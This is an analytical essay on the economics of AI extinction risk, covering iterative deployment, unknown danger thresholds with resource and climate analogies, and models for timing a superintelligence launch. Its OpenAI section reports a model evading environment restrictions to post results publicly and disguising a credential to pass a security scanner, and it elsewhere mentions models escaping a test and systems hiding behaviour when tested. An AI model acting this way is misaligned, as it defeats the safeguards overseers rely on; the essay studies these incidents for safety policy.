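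Some people concerned about extinction think society doesn't need to wait for a disaster. *Warning shots*, another 2026 essay, points out that governments grasped the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. It argues that politicians will act once they realise that a single AI accident could kill them too, and that less harmful incidents, such as the one at Hugging Face, can help get their attention. If this is right, society could learn from theory and small incidents much of what Gans expects it to learn from use. But the nuclear example is only partly reassuring, since governments that understood the danger still built the weapons.

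There is some reason to expect survivable warnings from AI. Developers replace their models often, so a model with harmful goals might act before it is replaced, even if it is still too weak to succeed. The Hugging Face incident shows that models can break out of a test while people can still detect and stop them. It doesn't show that a much stronger model's first attempt would also fail.

### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

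OpenAI has made learning by doing part of its safety policy, under the name *iterative deployment*. The idea is to release gradually stronger systems and use the experience with each to make the next one safer. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), the company argued that deploying less powerful systems would help avoid situations where people have only "one shot to get it right". It also said that planning without practical experience was very difficult because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong.

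OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that this policy depends on how AI progresses. The company once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, in which case experience with weak systems would teach little about the dangerous one, and the best preparation would be to practise extreme caution early. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2. It now expects continuous progress, which would make today's system a good guide to the next. The news site The Decoder, in *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, noted that the new view also suits the company's commercial strategy.

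The best evidence for the policy comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. A limited group of staff used it under monitoring, and it behaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not predicted. For example, it got around restrictions on its computing environment to post results on a public website, and it disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and built a monitor that checks a whole sequence of actions instead of one at a time. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged the missed cases minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

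This was small-scale learning by doing that was stopped early, but it was not completely reversible. The model had posted a new way to speed up the training of a small language model. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other people had already seen it and used it in a series of record-breaking entries. This leak was harmless, but OpenAI could not have recalled dangerous information either.

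The same episode also shows that weaker systems may reveal little about stronger ones. Earlier models gave up when they met the restrictions, whereas the new one spent an hour looking for a way around them and found one. The earlier models behaved well partly because they were less persistent, so their behaviour was weak evidence of how a more persistent model would behave.

If developers use a weak system to learn about a stronger one, they discover only the dangers that both systems share, even if everyone uses the weak one. Gans's formula can show how much this limit matters. Suppose the stronger system has a 20% chance of being dangerous.

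| Chance that the weak system would show the danger | Chance of danger after a clean record |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 18% |

OpenAI itself calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions, but expects sudden changes that make existing safety methods stop working. Greater AI ability may cause both such a change and more dangerous failures, so the two could come at the same time. The number in the left-hand column would then be lowest when society most needed it to be high.

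thezvi also objects that releasing a model does more than produce evidence. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 set off a surge of spending on AI and brought OpenAI money and attention. This may have shortened the time available to use whatever people learned from it. Gans's model leaves out this effect, since one planner decides how fast everybody moves.

A developer can reduce some of these risks by choosing how to deploy. thezvi thinks a company can responsibly be bolder with a model it runs on its own computers, because it can switch the model off. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy them and the company can't take them back.

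Koh and Sanguanmoo judge in hindsight that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal about AI's benefits and dangers. The first reason is weak evidence that going ahead was right, since a few years without significant harm reveal little about the risk of a rare catastrophe. The second is stronger, because the July 2026 incidents exposed failures that people could study and partly fix.

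According to thezvi, iterative deployment makes sense only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop. OpenAI met this condition on a small scale when it paused its long-running model after seeing the failures. In 2023 the company also said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted, but it did not specify what evidence would convince it of such a shift.

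## Unknown danger thresholds and learning by approaching them

Suppose AI causes a catastrophe as soon as it passes some fixed level of ability, and nobody knows where this *threshold* lies. Developers who release gradually stronger systems learn from each safe release that the threshold is no lower than that system's level. A planner who has no other source of evidence should choose a stopping point at the outset and keep to it, even if every release before that point has been safe.

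### A threshold between 0 and 1

Measure ability on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere on it. Reaching level x is worth 1 + 5x if humanity survives and nothing if it does not. From a safe starting level x0, the chance of reaching x alive is (1 − x)/(1 − x0), so aiming for x is worth

(1 − x)(1 + 5x)/(1 − x0).

The starting level affects only the denominator, which the planner cannot change, so the best target is the x that maximizes (1 − x)(1 + 5x). For any start below 0.4, that target is 0.4. A planner already above 0.4 should stop.

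| Safe level so far | Value of stopping there | Best target | Chance of extinction on the way | Value of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 40% | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 25% | 2.25 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 14% | 2.57 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.6 | 0 | 4 |

At the start, advancing by 0.01 brings a 1% risk and raises the payoff by 5%. At 0.4, the threshold must lie somewhere in the remaining 0.6 of the scale, so the next 0.01 brings a 1.7% risk. That step also raises the payoff by 1.7%, and beyond this point the risk is larger than the gain.

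Surviving to 0.4 raises the planner's average estimate of the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, but it gives no reason to go further. A plan to stop at 0.4 applies only if everyone is still alive at 0.4, so the planner already took survival into account when choosing it. The same was true of Jones's simple model when survival was the only evidence. A planner who can reconsider after every step gets 1.8, the same as one who commits at the start, so this kind of learning adds no option value.

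Smaller steps don't improve the odds of survival either. A planner who goes first to 0.2 and then to 0.4 has an 80% chance of surviving the first step and a 75% chance of surviving the second, which gives 60% overall, the same as going straight to 0.4.

Evidence gathered without approaching the threshold is much more useful. If researchers could locate the threshold in advance, the planner would go right up to it, with an average value of 3.5 and no risk of extinction. Even learning only whether the threshold is above or below 0.5 would raise the plan's value from 1.8 to 2.36 and cut the chance of extinction from 40% to 15%.

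The stopping point depends on where the planner thinks the threshold could be. Suppose there is a 60% chance that it lies between 0.4 and 0.5, and otherwise there is no threshold. Stopping at 0.4 is worth 3, while going to 1 is worth 2.4. But a society that had already passed 0.5 safely should continue to 1, because it would face no further danger. Two societies that started with the same beliefs can therefore have different best policies just because one has gone further than the other.

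### Aquifers and shared resources

Economists developed this theory for natural resources. *Uncertainty and Irreversibility in Groundwater Resource Management* (Tsur and Zemel, 1994; final version 1995) studies an underground reservoir that salt water permanently ruins if its stock of fresh water falls below an unknown level. Rain refills the reservoir, so a manager can keep the stock steady by extracting only as much water as flows in.

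If the manager knows the threshold, one long-run stock is best, whatever the starting point. If the threshold is unknown, the manager should hold the stock steady anywhere within a range. Within this range, extracting more would be worthwhile if the manager knew it was safe, but not at the risk of losing all future water. A manager who starts above the range should draw the stock down to the top of the range and stop there. In Tsur and Zemel's numerical example, a manager who starts with a full reservoir lowers the stock by 59% as much as one who knows that the threshold is too low to affect the plan.

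Because the reservoir refills, the manager could in principle test a low level, let the water rise again and use the result later. Tsur and Zemel proved that this is never necessary, because there is always a best plan in which the stock moves in only one direction.

*Threatening thresholds?* (Diekert, 2017) models a resource that replenishes fully each period unless people take too much. It finds that a single owner should increase use in one step in the first period, if at all. Splitting the increase into several steps leaves the total risk unchanged but delays the benefit. The more the owner can already use safely, the smaller the increase should be, because the owner has less to gain and more to lose.

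Diekert assumes that people have already learned all they can from similar resources, and compares the situation to blowing up a balloon. Experience with other balloons gives a good idea of what size is safe, but not of when this one will burst. Nobody has comparable experience with very capable AI, so there may be more to learn before approaching the threshold.

Several users who act independently take more risk than a single owner would, because each keeps the whole immediate benefit of extra use while all of them share the risk of collapse. A successful increase also shows the other users that a higher level is safe, and since nobody is rewarded for this, each user has less reason to take the risk. In Diekert's worked example, the first effect is stronger. The table applies his formulas to a resource of size 1 with a threshold equally likely to be anywhere, when total use of 0.3 is already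 known to be safe. It shows the new level of use, with the chance of collapse in brackets.

| Users | Next period counts 80% as much | Next period counts 95% as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 (13%) | 0.35 (7%) |
| 5 | 0.63 (46%) | 0.39 (14%) |
| 10 | 0.92 (88%) | 0.46 (22%) |

Diekert calls the first discount rate unreasonably high and chose it to make the effect visible. The table shows the more cautious of two possible outcomes. In the other, each user expects the others to take everything, so taking everything is the best response. In the cautious outcome, users who survive their one increase have no reason to go further, and stopping is then best for the whole group too.

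### How much tipping points raise a carbon price

Climate economists have estimated how much caution an unknown threshold justifies. In *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, Lemoine and Traeger (2012) added such a threshold to the DICE climate model. It is equally likely to be at any temperature between the highest already reached and 4.27°C of warming. Crossing it either makes the climate permanently more sensitive to carbon dioxide or permanently reduces the ability of forests, soils and oceans to absorb the gas.

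The further the world warms without crossing the threshold, the more likely the next tenth of a degree is to cross it. At 0.73°C of warming, roughly the model's starting point in 2005, that chance is 2.8%. It rises to 5.6% if the world reaches 2.5°C without crossing the threshold.

| | No tipping point | Strong climate feedback | Strong loss of carbon absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best carbon tax in 2015, per ton of CO2 | $10 | $13.50 | $14 |
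| Peak warming if the threshold is not crossed | 3.3°C | 2.8°C | 3.0°C |

If the threshold could be no higher than 3°C, the tax would be as high as $16.50. Extreme aversion to poorly understood probabilities made less difference, adding 6% to the 2015 tax for tipping points of medium strength. In the published version, *Watch Your Step*, Lemoine and Traeger (2014) found that tipping points raise the tax by more as time passes and lower peak warming by up to 0.5°C.

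These effects are modest partly because people survive the tipping point and can adjust their policy afterwards. Even the planner who limits warming to 2.8°C accepts about a 58% chance of crossing the threshold on the way. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how much a possible extinction threshold should slow AI. According to Lemoine and Traeger, a 1996 article by Tsur and Zemel also treated temperatures already reached as safe, but set the cost of a catastrophe in advance instead of modelling society's response.

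Most of the tax increase comes from the fact that emissions affect the chance of tipping. Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2010), in *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts*, showed why this matters, using a fishery as their main example. They compared a collapse that destroys all the fish with a change that only slows their growth:

| Effect of the change | Manager cannot affect the risk | Larger stock lowers the risk |
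|---|---|---|
| Destroys the stock | Harvest more | Either direction |
| Slows growth | No change | Harvest less |

A risk of collapse that the manager can't affect makes fish left in the sea a worse investment, so the manager should catch more now. Suppose the stock grows by s(1 − s) a year, where s is its size as a share of the maximum, and the discount rate is 5%. The best stock is then 47.5% of the maximum. An unavoidable 5% yearly risk of collapse lowers it to 45%. But if the yearly risk falls linearly from 10% when the sea is almost empty to zero when the stock is at its maximum, the best stock rises to about 59%.

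Extinction is closest to the top row. Someone who thinks AI will cause it regardless of policy has a reason to enjoy AI's benefits while they last. Only someone who thinks policy can change the odds has a reason for restraint. Polasky and colleagues use a hazard rate instead of a threshold, which they note leaves out learning from experience.

### When warnings come before the threshold

Small steps become valuable if the planner can get a warning before crossing the threshold. In the example with a scale from 0 to 1, suppose the planner advances by 0.1 at a time, checks for a warning before each step, and stops if there is one. A warning can appear only when the threshold is less than 0.1 away, so there are no false alarms.

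| Chance that a nearby threshold gives a warning | Highest level to try | Chance of extinction | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 40% | 1.80 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 30% | 2.28 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 16% | 2.76 |
| 100% | 0.9 | 0 | 3.25 |

Better warnings allow the planner to go further at less risk. The chance to reconsider now has value, because the planner may see something that changes the plan while everyone is still alive. Step size matters for the same reason. Even with completely reliable warnings, a planner whose first step was to 0.4 would have a 40% chance of causing extinction before seeing a warning. If the planner then continued carefully, the plan's value would still be only 2.55.

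This is the best theoretical argument for releasing AI in small increments. But it works only if there are warnings, and a long series of safe releases does not show that there will be any. People must also recognise a warning and act on it in time, as with the accidents discussed earlier.

Diekert found that small steps also make sense when a small overshoot does less damage than a large one. In one version of his model, crossing the threshold stops the resource from replenishing, but people can still use whatever is left. A patient owner then approaches the final level gradually. This reason for small steps doesn't apply to extinction, because a small overshoot is as bad as a large one.

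Progress can also be gradual for reasons unrelated to learning. If technical limits prevent developers from reaching their target in one year, they will take several, as the owner in Diekert's model does when each increase has a maximum size. So AI improving in steps is not evidence that anyone is using those steps to look for danger.

### When the damage comes late

The damage from a threshold may also come only after a delay. In Lemoine and Traeger's climate model, temperatures keep rising after carbon dioxide has stopped accumulating, so the world can cross a threshold years after the emissions that caused the crossing. Because of this inertia, temperature peaks only once carbon dioxide is already falling, whereas without it the best policy would hold the temperature for decades at the highest level that had proved safe.

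In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) model the case in which society has already crossed the threshold but the catastrophe has not yet arrived. They call the danger left by earlier advances the *legacy* of the past, and calculate it from the planner's original beliefs and the record of levels reached.

The record matters because it changes the chance that a catastrophe is already on its way. Suppose society is at 0.4 on the scale above, and a catastrophe arrives ten years on average after society triggers it. If society leapt to 0.4 yesterday, the chance that one is on its way is 40%. If it climbed there steadily over 40 years, the chance is only 14%, because most catastrophes triggered along the way would have arrived by now. After a leap, ten years without a catastrophe would lower the chance from 40% to 20%, and thirty would lower it to 3%.

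Liski and Salanié found that the best policy may be to stop advancing and resume later, whereas Diekert's is a single increase. An earlier version, *Tipping points, delays, and the control of catastrophes* (Salanié and Liski, 2019), describes rapid experiments followed by more cautious periods of waiting to see what happens.

Diekert also considered delays but found that users should still increase their use once or never. Pausing would give them no useful information, because in his model they discover that they have gone too far only when the resource collapses, and the collapse is equally bad however far they have gone.

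Pausing is therefore useful only if society can act on what it learns. Suppose signs of trouble appear a few years after society crosses the threshold, and it can still retreat if it has not taken another step of 0.1. If society pauses after each step until any signs would have appeared, it always finds out in time to retreat. Before subtracting the cost of the years lost, this policy is worth 3.25, the same as a reliable advance warning. If extinction comes without any signs, or nobody can prevent it once it is under way, pausing reassures survivors without reducing their risk.

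Crépin and Nævdal (2020), in *Inertia Risk*, put the delay in the hazard rate itself, which responds only gradually to changes in physical conditions. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Adding realism to risks* (2019) explains that this combines two common approaches, one in which a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually and one in which the hazard rate responds immediately to what people do. With inertia, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens can be anything from zero to one, depending on the path society has taken.

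The risk from AI might respond just as gradually to a halt in development. Existing systems would remain in use, and people would keep finding new and possibly dangerous uses for them. In that case, a planner who expected the danger to end as soon as development stopped would stop too late.

### Is the danger from AI a threshold?

If catastrophe occurs at a fixed but unknown threshold, surviving past advances is less reassuring about the next one than it would be under other descriptions of the danger. Suppose there are 100 possible advances in AI, and the first has a 1% chance of causing extinction. The table compares three descriptions of the danger that fit this assumption. After n advances, survivors receive a payoff of 1 + 0.05n, as in the earlier example.

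| | Threshold equally likely at any advance | Every advance has a 1% risk | Every advance has a 2% risk, or none does (even odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of the first advance | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Risk of the next after 40 safe ones | 1.7% | 1% | 0.6% |
| Risk of the next after 80 safe ones | 5% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Best place to stop | 40 | about 80 | 100 |

After the same 40 safe advances, the planner has reason to expect more danger from the next one in the first column and less in the last. In all three cases the planner can choose the stopping place at the start, because the only thing it learns along the way is still whether it has survived. But a planner who assumes the wrong description could stop far too early or far too late.

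Some dangers look like thresholds. An AI cannot escape from a laboratory until it can defeat the laboratory's safeguards, and it may show no sign of danger before then. OpenAI's long-running model, which found a way around restrictions that had stopped earlier models, is a mild example. Diekert cites Lemoine and Traeger's view that tipping is not really random, and that it is modeled as a random hazard because we don't know what triggers it. He objects to the usual hazard-rate models because they make a catastrophe inevitable even if people stop adding to the danger.

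A danger threshold for AI would probably not stay fixed. Better safeguards would raise it, while giving AI systems more access to money, computers and weapons would lower it. Whether a system is dangerous also depends on more than its ability. Two equally able models may pursue different goals after training, so a good record for one does not prove that the other is safe. This danger is closer to a step hazard, because a new risk arises each time developers train a model. Misuse is closer to a state hazard, because criminals can keep using existing AI even if its abilities never improve.

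A mixture of the three therefore seems more plausible than a single threshold. Part of the danger depends on defeating safeguards, and developers should not take past success as a sign that the next step is safer in this respect. Another part depends on how reliably training produces harmless goals. Past success is some evidence of safety there, but only if a harmful model would have revealed itself.

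Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, applied thresholds directly to AI. He assumes that some property of an AI system, such as the computing power used to train it or its degree of independence, varies randomly around a critical value. The system does no damage while the property is below that value, but if the property rises above it, the system jumps to a different state and may do a great deal of damage. Under certain assumptions, the chance of an extremely large loss is almost the same as the chance of crossing the critical value, so developers could limit the risk of such a loss by keeping the property well below that value.

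The chance of crossing the critical value nearly equals the chance of an enormous loss only if losses become enormous immediately past that value. In Perrier's main example, the size of the jump grows with the square root of the distance past the critical value, so the largest losses require a large overshoot, and the chance of crossing is only an upper limit on the chance of such a loss. Perrier also includes no planner who learns or chooses when to stop, and no data on where a critical value might be. He calls it an open question which property of an AI system developers should measure.

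## Choosing a launch date while safety improves

In models with an unknown threshold, the danger stays the same and the planner chooses how far to take AI. If safety research lowers the danger, the planner also has to choose when to launch. Launching earlier carries a higher risk of catastrophe, but waiting leaves people exposed for longer to dangers that AI might have removed.

### Binder's rule

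Damon Binder published a very simple model of this choice in 2021. In it, humanity can launch a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, at any time. If the launch goes well, the AI permanently protects humanity from all other threats. If it goes badly, everyone dies. Until the launch, other causes such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics carry a background extinction risk of m per year. The background risk is a state hazard and the launch risk is a step hazard.

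The planner wants the highest chance that humanity survives both. If the launch risk starts at p0 and falls at a rate of s a year, the chance of success from launching in year t is

e^(−mt)·(1 − p0·e^(−st)).

The first factor is the chance of surviving until the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well.

Now suppose the launch risk has fallen to p. Waiting another year lowers the launch risk by about s·p. It also costs about m·(1 − p), because a background catastrophe makes a difference only if the launch would have succeeded. Waiting therefore pays as long as s·p is greater than m·(1 − p), which means as long as

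p > m/(m + s).

If the background risk is 1% a year and the launch risk starts at 50% and falls at 10% a year, the planner should launch when the launch risk reaches 0.01/0.11, or about 9%. That takes ln(0.5/0.091)/0.1, or 17 years. There is a 16% chance that something else destroys humanity in the meantime, but waiting raises the overall chance of success from 50% to 77%. If the background risk is 2.5% a year, the planner should launch when the launch risk reaches 20%, after about nine years.

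The starting risk affects how long the planner waits but not the risk at which the planner launches. The size of the prize doesn't affect the risk at launch either, because a planner who waits can still win the prize later.

Different decision-makers may have different values of m. For humanity as a whole, a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year would justify waiting until the launch risk falls to about 1%. A government that sees a 2.5% yearly chance of its own destruction would launch once that risk fell to 20%. Binder warned that spreading safety techniques could therefore increase the danger, by making a launch acceptable to such a government long before it is good for humanity. This would happen only if something such as an international agreement would otherwise have held the government back, because an unrestrained government would launch at 20% anyway.

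### Pausing before a long period of AI use

The danger in Binder's model comes all at once, while in Houlden's extension of Jones's simple model it continues for as long as the AI runs. Besides the six-month pause described earlier, Houlden considered a planner who chooses how long to pause. The AI's hazard rate starts at 1% a year and falls at 10% a year during the pause.

In one case, the best pause lasted five years and cut the hazard rate to 0.6%. In another, it lasted 13 years and cut the rate to 0.27%. A lower discount rate made the best pause longer. The planner also ran the AI for longer afterwards, because each year of use was less dangerous.

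In Houlden's original results, pausing was worthwhile only if safety improved quickly and the planner either had a low gamma or discounted the future very little. But in August 2025 Houlden reported a mistake in the code, which had found plans that were better than similar ones but not always the best overall. With the mistake corrected, pausing is worthwhile in more cases than the original results suggested.

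### The best date for people alive today

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) asks which launch date would be best for people already alive. For them, the main danger of waiting is that they may die of ordinary causes before the launch. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. Bostrom compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

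He begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. With a launch risk of x, launching gives people longer lives on average if

(1 − x)·1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

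This is a now-or-never test like Jones's adoption model, and the limit is much lower if the planner can wait for safety to improve. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%), m1 the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which the launch risk falls. The planner should launch once that risk is no higher than

(m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

This is almost the same as Binder's rule, with people's own death rate in place of the extinction rate. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the limit is 19%. A launch risk of 95% passes the now-or-never test, but the planner should still wait 15.5 years for the risk to fall to 19%.

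With a starting risk of 50% and the same rate of progress, the best delay is 9.4 years. About 21% of people alive today would die during that time. Even so, average remaining life expectancy would be about 910 years, compared with 700 years with an immediate launch.

These are some of the best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the risk of launching today:

| Share of the risk removed each year | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 95% risk |
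|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The published table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A reader who recalculated the results found the misprint, and Bostrom's formula confirms the correction.)

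Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. When progress is very slow, waiting makes the launch hardly any safer, and people die in the meantime. When progress is very fast, the risk soon falls so low that there is little left to gain by waiting longer. The longest delays come in between, when the starting risk is high and safety improves slowly but steadily.

### Discounting and the quality of life

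In the basic model, a year of life in the distant future counts as much as one today. The next table shows how the best delay shifts when Bostrom changes this assumption and then adds two more assumptions. The starting risk is 50%.

| Assumptions | Safety work removes 10% of the risk a year | Safety work removes 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years | none |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
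| Also, life after launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | none |
| Also, extra years of life gradually lose value | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting favours waiting because it reduces the value of the centuries that people might gain. By Bostrom's formulas, a 3% discount rate lowers the now-or-never limit from 97% to 44%. A better life after the launch favours launching sooner. If the improvement is large enough, a higher discount rate also favours launching sooner, because an impatient planner wants the better life soon.

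The last row uses a gamma of 0.26, which Bostrom took from studies of how people value longer lives. This gamma applies to years of life instead of consumption, so it isn't directly comparable with the values in Jones's models.

Even an infinitely good life after the launch would not always justify launching at once. With a 3% discount rate and 10% safety progress, the planner should wait if the risk is above 34%. In Jones's adoption model, by contrast, a large enough payoff can justify almost any risk if utility is unbounded. When the planner can choose the launch date, waiting offers the same payoff later with better odds, so a larger payoff also makes it more important that the launch succeeds.

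The best date also varies from person to person. Under the basic formula, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone who expects to live ten more years should want a launch in about four months, when the risk is 48%. Someone who expects to live 60 more years should want to wait almost 13 years, until the risk is 13%. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would bring the date forward, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain.

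### Why a short pause may be best once the system exists

In the model so far, safety improves at a constant rate and humanity can launch at any time. Bostrom next supposes that developing a system capable of becoming a superintelligence takes some years. Until then, safety researchers can study only weaker systems and theory. Once the system exists, they can examine it directly and use its abilities in their own work. Bostrom expects this to produce rapid progress at first, then slower progress as researchers run out of easier problems.

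In one of his scenarios the system already exists, and the risk falls

- at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years;
- at 25% a year for the next year;
- at 5% a year for the following five years;
- at 2% a year after that.

If the starting risk is 50%, the first 1.3 years of this schedule lower it to 26%, while about 3% of people die from ordinary causes. The next five years would lower it only to 20%, while about 12% of the survivors would die. The planner should therefore launch after 1.3 years. The best pause is under four months at a starting risk of 5% and 6.3 years at 80%. These scenarios also include the discounting, better lives and diminishing value of extra years from the previous table.

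The planner may also want to develop the system faster and then pause before launching it, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another scenario, the system would normally take five years to build, and safety would improve by only 5% a year in the meantime. With a starting risk of 50%, the best plan is to build the system immediately if possible, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years before it would otherwise have existed.

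The recommendation to hurry depends on a burst of safety progress once the system exists. Bostrom gives plausible reasons to expect this burst but no data. He also assumes that building and studying the system cannot cause the catastrophe. The models that escaped from an OpenAI test in 2026 are a reason to doubt that assumption. If a dangerous system could escape before anyone decided to launch it, some of the launch risk would begin with the pause, and safety progress made before the pause would be worth more.

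The best pause also depends on the background death rate. Bostrom considers a medical breakthrough that reduces mortality to the level of healthy 20-year-olds before the launch. In the first scenario, with a starting risk of 80%, this lengthens the best pause from 6.3 years to 18 years, or to almost 34 years if the discount rate is 1.5% instead of 3%. If weaker AI systems make the world more dangerous and double the death rate, the best pause is only 2.6 years.

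### Testing before the launch

In all these models, the planner knows in advance how the launch risk will fall, so nothing that happens during the pause can change the plan. Bostrom's last model separates safety progress from information about how dangerous the system is.

1. When the system first exists, its risk is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. The planner doesn't know which and considers all seven equally likely, so the average risk is 50%.
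2. Safety work lowers the risk on the same schedule as before, whichever level is the true one.
3. Each time the risk has fallen by another 20% of its level at the previous test, researchers run a new test. The system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.
4. The planner uses Bayes's rule to update the probabilities of the seven levels.
5. Every 0.05 years, or about 18 days, the planner either launches or waits. The computer finds the best choice for each combination of date and beliefs by starting at the end and working backwards.

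Suppose the true risk when the system first exists is 80%. By the first test it has fallen to 64%, so the system has a 36% chance of passing. A single pass is therefore only modest evidence of safety, but several in a row are much stronger evidence. The next table applies Bostrom's rules to the scenario in which the system already exists and shows the average risk estimate of a planner who is still waiting.

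| Test | Time | Estimate without tests | If the system has passed every test | If it has failed every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 months | 40% | 24% | 64% |
| Second | 7 months | 32% | 13% | 56% |
| Third | 20 months | 26% | 8.5% | 47% |

Researchers test the system again only when they have made it safer, so the fourth test comes after about six years. If safety work stalls, the planner gets no new information at a time when it might be especially useful.

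Bostrom compares the best policy using these tests with the best fixed pause without them:

| Years until the system exists | Ordinary safety progress per year | Average pause without and with tests | Average risk at launch without and with tests | Welfare gain from tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3.9 and 5.1 years | 22.9% and 20.6% | 3.6% |
| 0 | 10% | 6.3 and 4.2 years | 15.4% and 16.9% | 3.0% |
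| 5 | 10% | 1.5 and 3.0 years | 15.1% and 11.5% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.3 and 1.1 years | 9.1% and 9.1% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.30 and 0.25 years | 4.2% and 4.2% | 0.1% |

"Ordinary" progress is the rate before the system exists and again from 1.3 to 6.3 years afterwards. The risks in the lower rows are so small partly because they also reflect progress made before the system exists.

Testing lengthens the average pause in four of Bostrom's eight scenarios and shortens it in the other four. In the second scenario, a planner who can't test waits more than six years even when the system was fairly safe from the start. A planner who can test can launch such systems early and spend longer on those that fail the tests. Testing slightly raises the average risk at launch, but people benefit from the time saved.

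The length of the pause depends on the system's starting risk as well as the schedule. In the first row, the planner waits an average of 1.4 years to launch a system with a starting risk of 1%, 4.9 years for one with a risk of 50%, and 8.9 years for one with a risk of 99%. Even the safest system is delayed, because the planner doesn't know at first that it is safe.

Bostrom concludes that the planner needs "an optimal policy that conditions on evidence" instead of a single launch date. He adds that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

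The welfare gain, which is the ordinary value of information, is small partly because Bostrom's tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. Real tests could be worse, because a dangerous system might recognise a test and hide its behaviour, a possibility his model leaves out.

### Should only living people count?

The main objection to Bostrom's results is that they leave out future generations. His calculations give no weight to people who would never be born because of an extinction, so they treat everyone dying at once as no worse than the same people dying separately at the same ages. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, adds that the calculations leave out most of what living people want. Many care about their descendants and the future of humanity, and would turn down a thousand years of life if it came with even a 1% chance of catastrophe. Haggstrom thinks a launch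 should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

Haggstrom also points out that Bostrom sometimes recommends launching at once with a 95% risk of catastrophe. Bostrom does so only in the basic model without discounting, and only if safety never improves. With 10% safety progress, the best delay at that risk is 15.5 years.

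Another critic noted that Bostrom's now-or-never formula treats a 97% chance of killing everyone the same as killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live longer. Almost everybody would reject the second option. In the discussion below *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he had not meant to show that a 97% risk was acceptable. The formula shows only that average life expectancy would rise, and it leaves out fairness and the declining value of extra years.

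In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom defended his choice to consider only existing people. He doesn't claim that considering only them is right, but thinks this view could be part of a more plausible one. He added that people's wish for their children to live long favours waiting, while the same wish for their parents favours hurrying. He also thinks governments act more as if they serve present citizens than all possible future people. A critic answered that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. Bostrom replied that they spend far less on these problems than on people alive today.

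Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, goes further and argues for developing AI faster because of the benefits to living people. Barnett observes that hardly anyone asks for a justification in terms of the next billion years when discussing other subjects. That is a reasonable challenge to people who rely on the very distant future, but someone who cares about only the next few generations can still think extinction is much worse than the deaths of eight billion individuals.

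This disagreement greatly changes the value of m in Binder's rule. If someone cares only about living people, m is roughly those people's death rate, but if they care only about the survival of humanity, it is the much lower chance of extinction from other causes. The following results again assume a starting risk of 50% that falls at 10% a year.

| Background risk per year | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait |
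|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (the average death rate in Bostrom's model) | 20% | 9 years |
| 1% | 9% | 17 years |
| 0.1% | 1% | 39 years |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 62 years |

Bostrom notes that on this longer view, even very long delays can be best if they make extinction less likely. He leaves a full analysis for future work.

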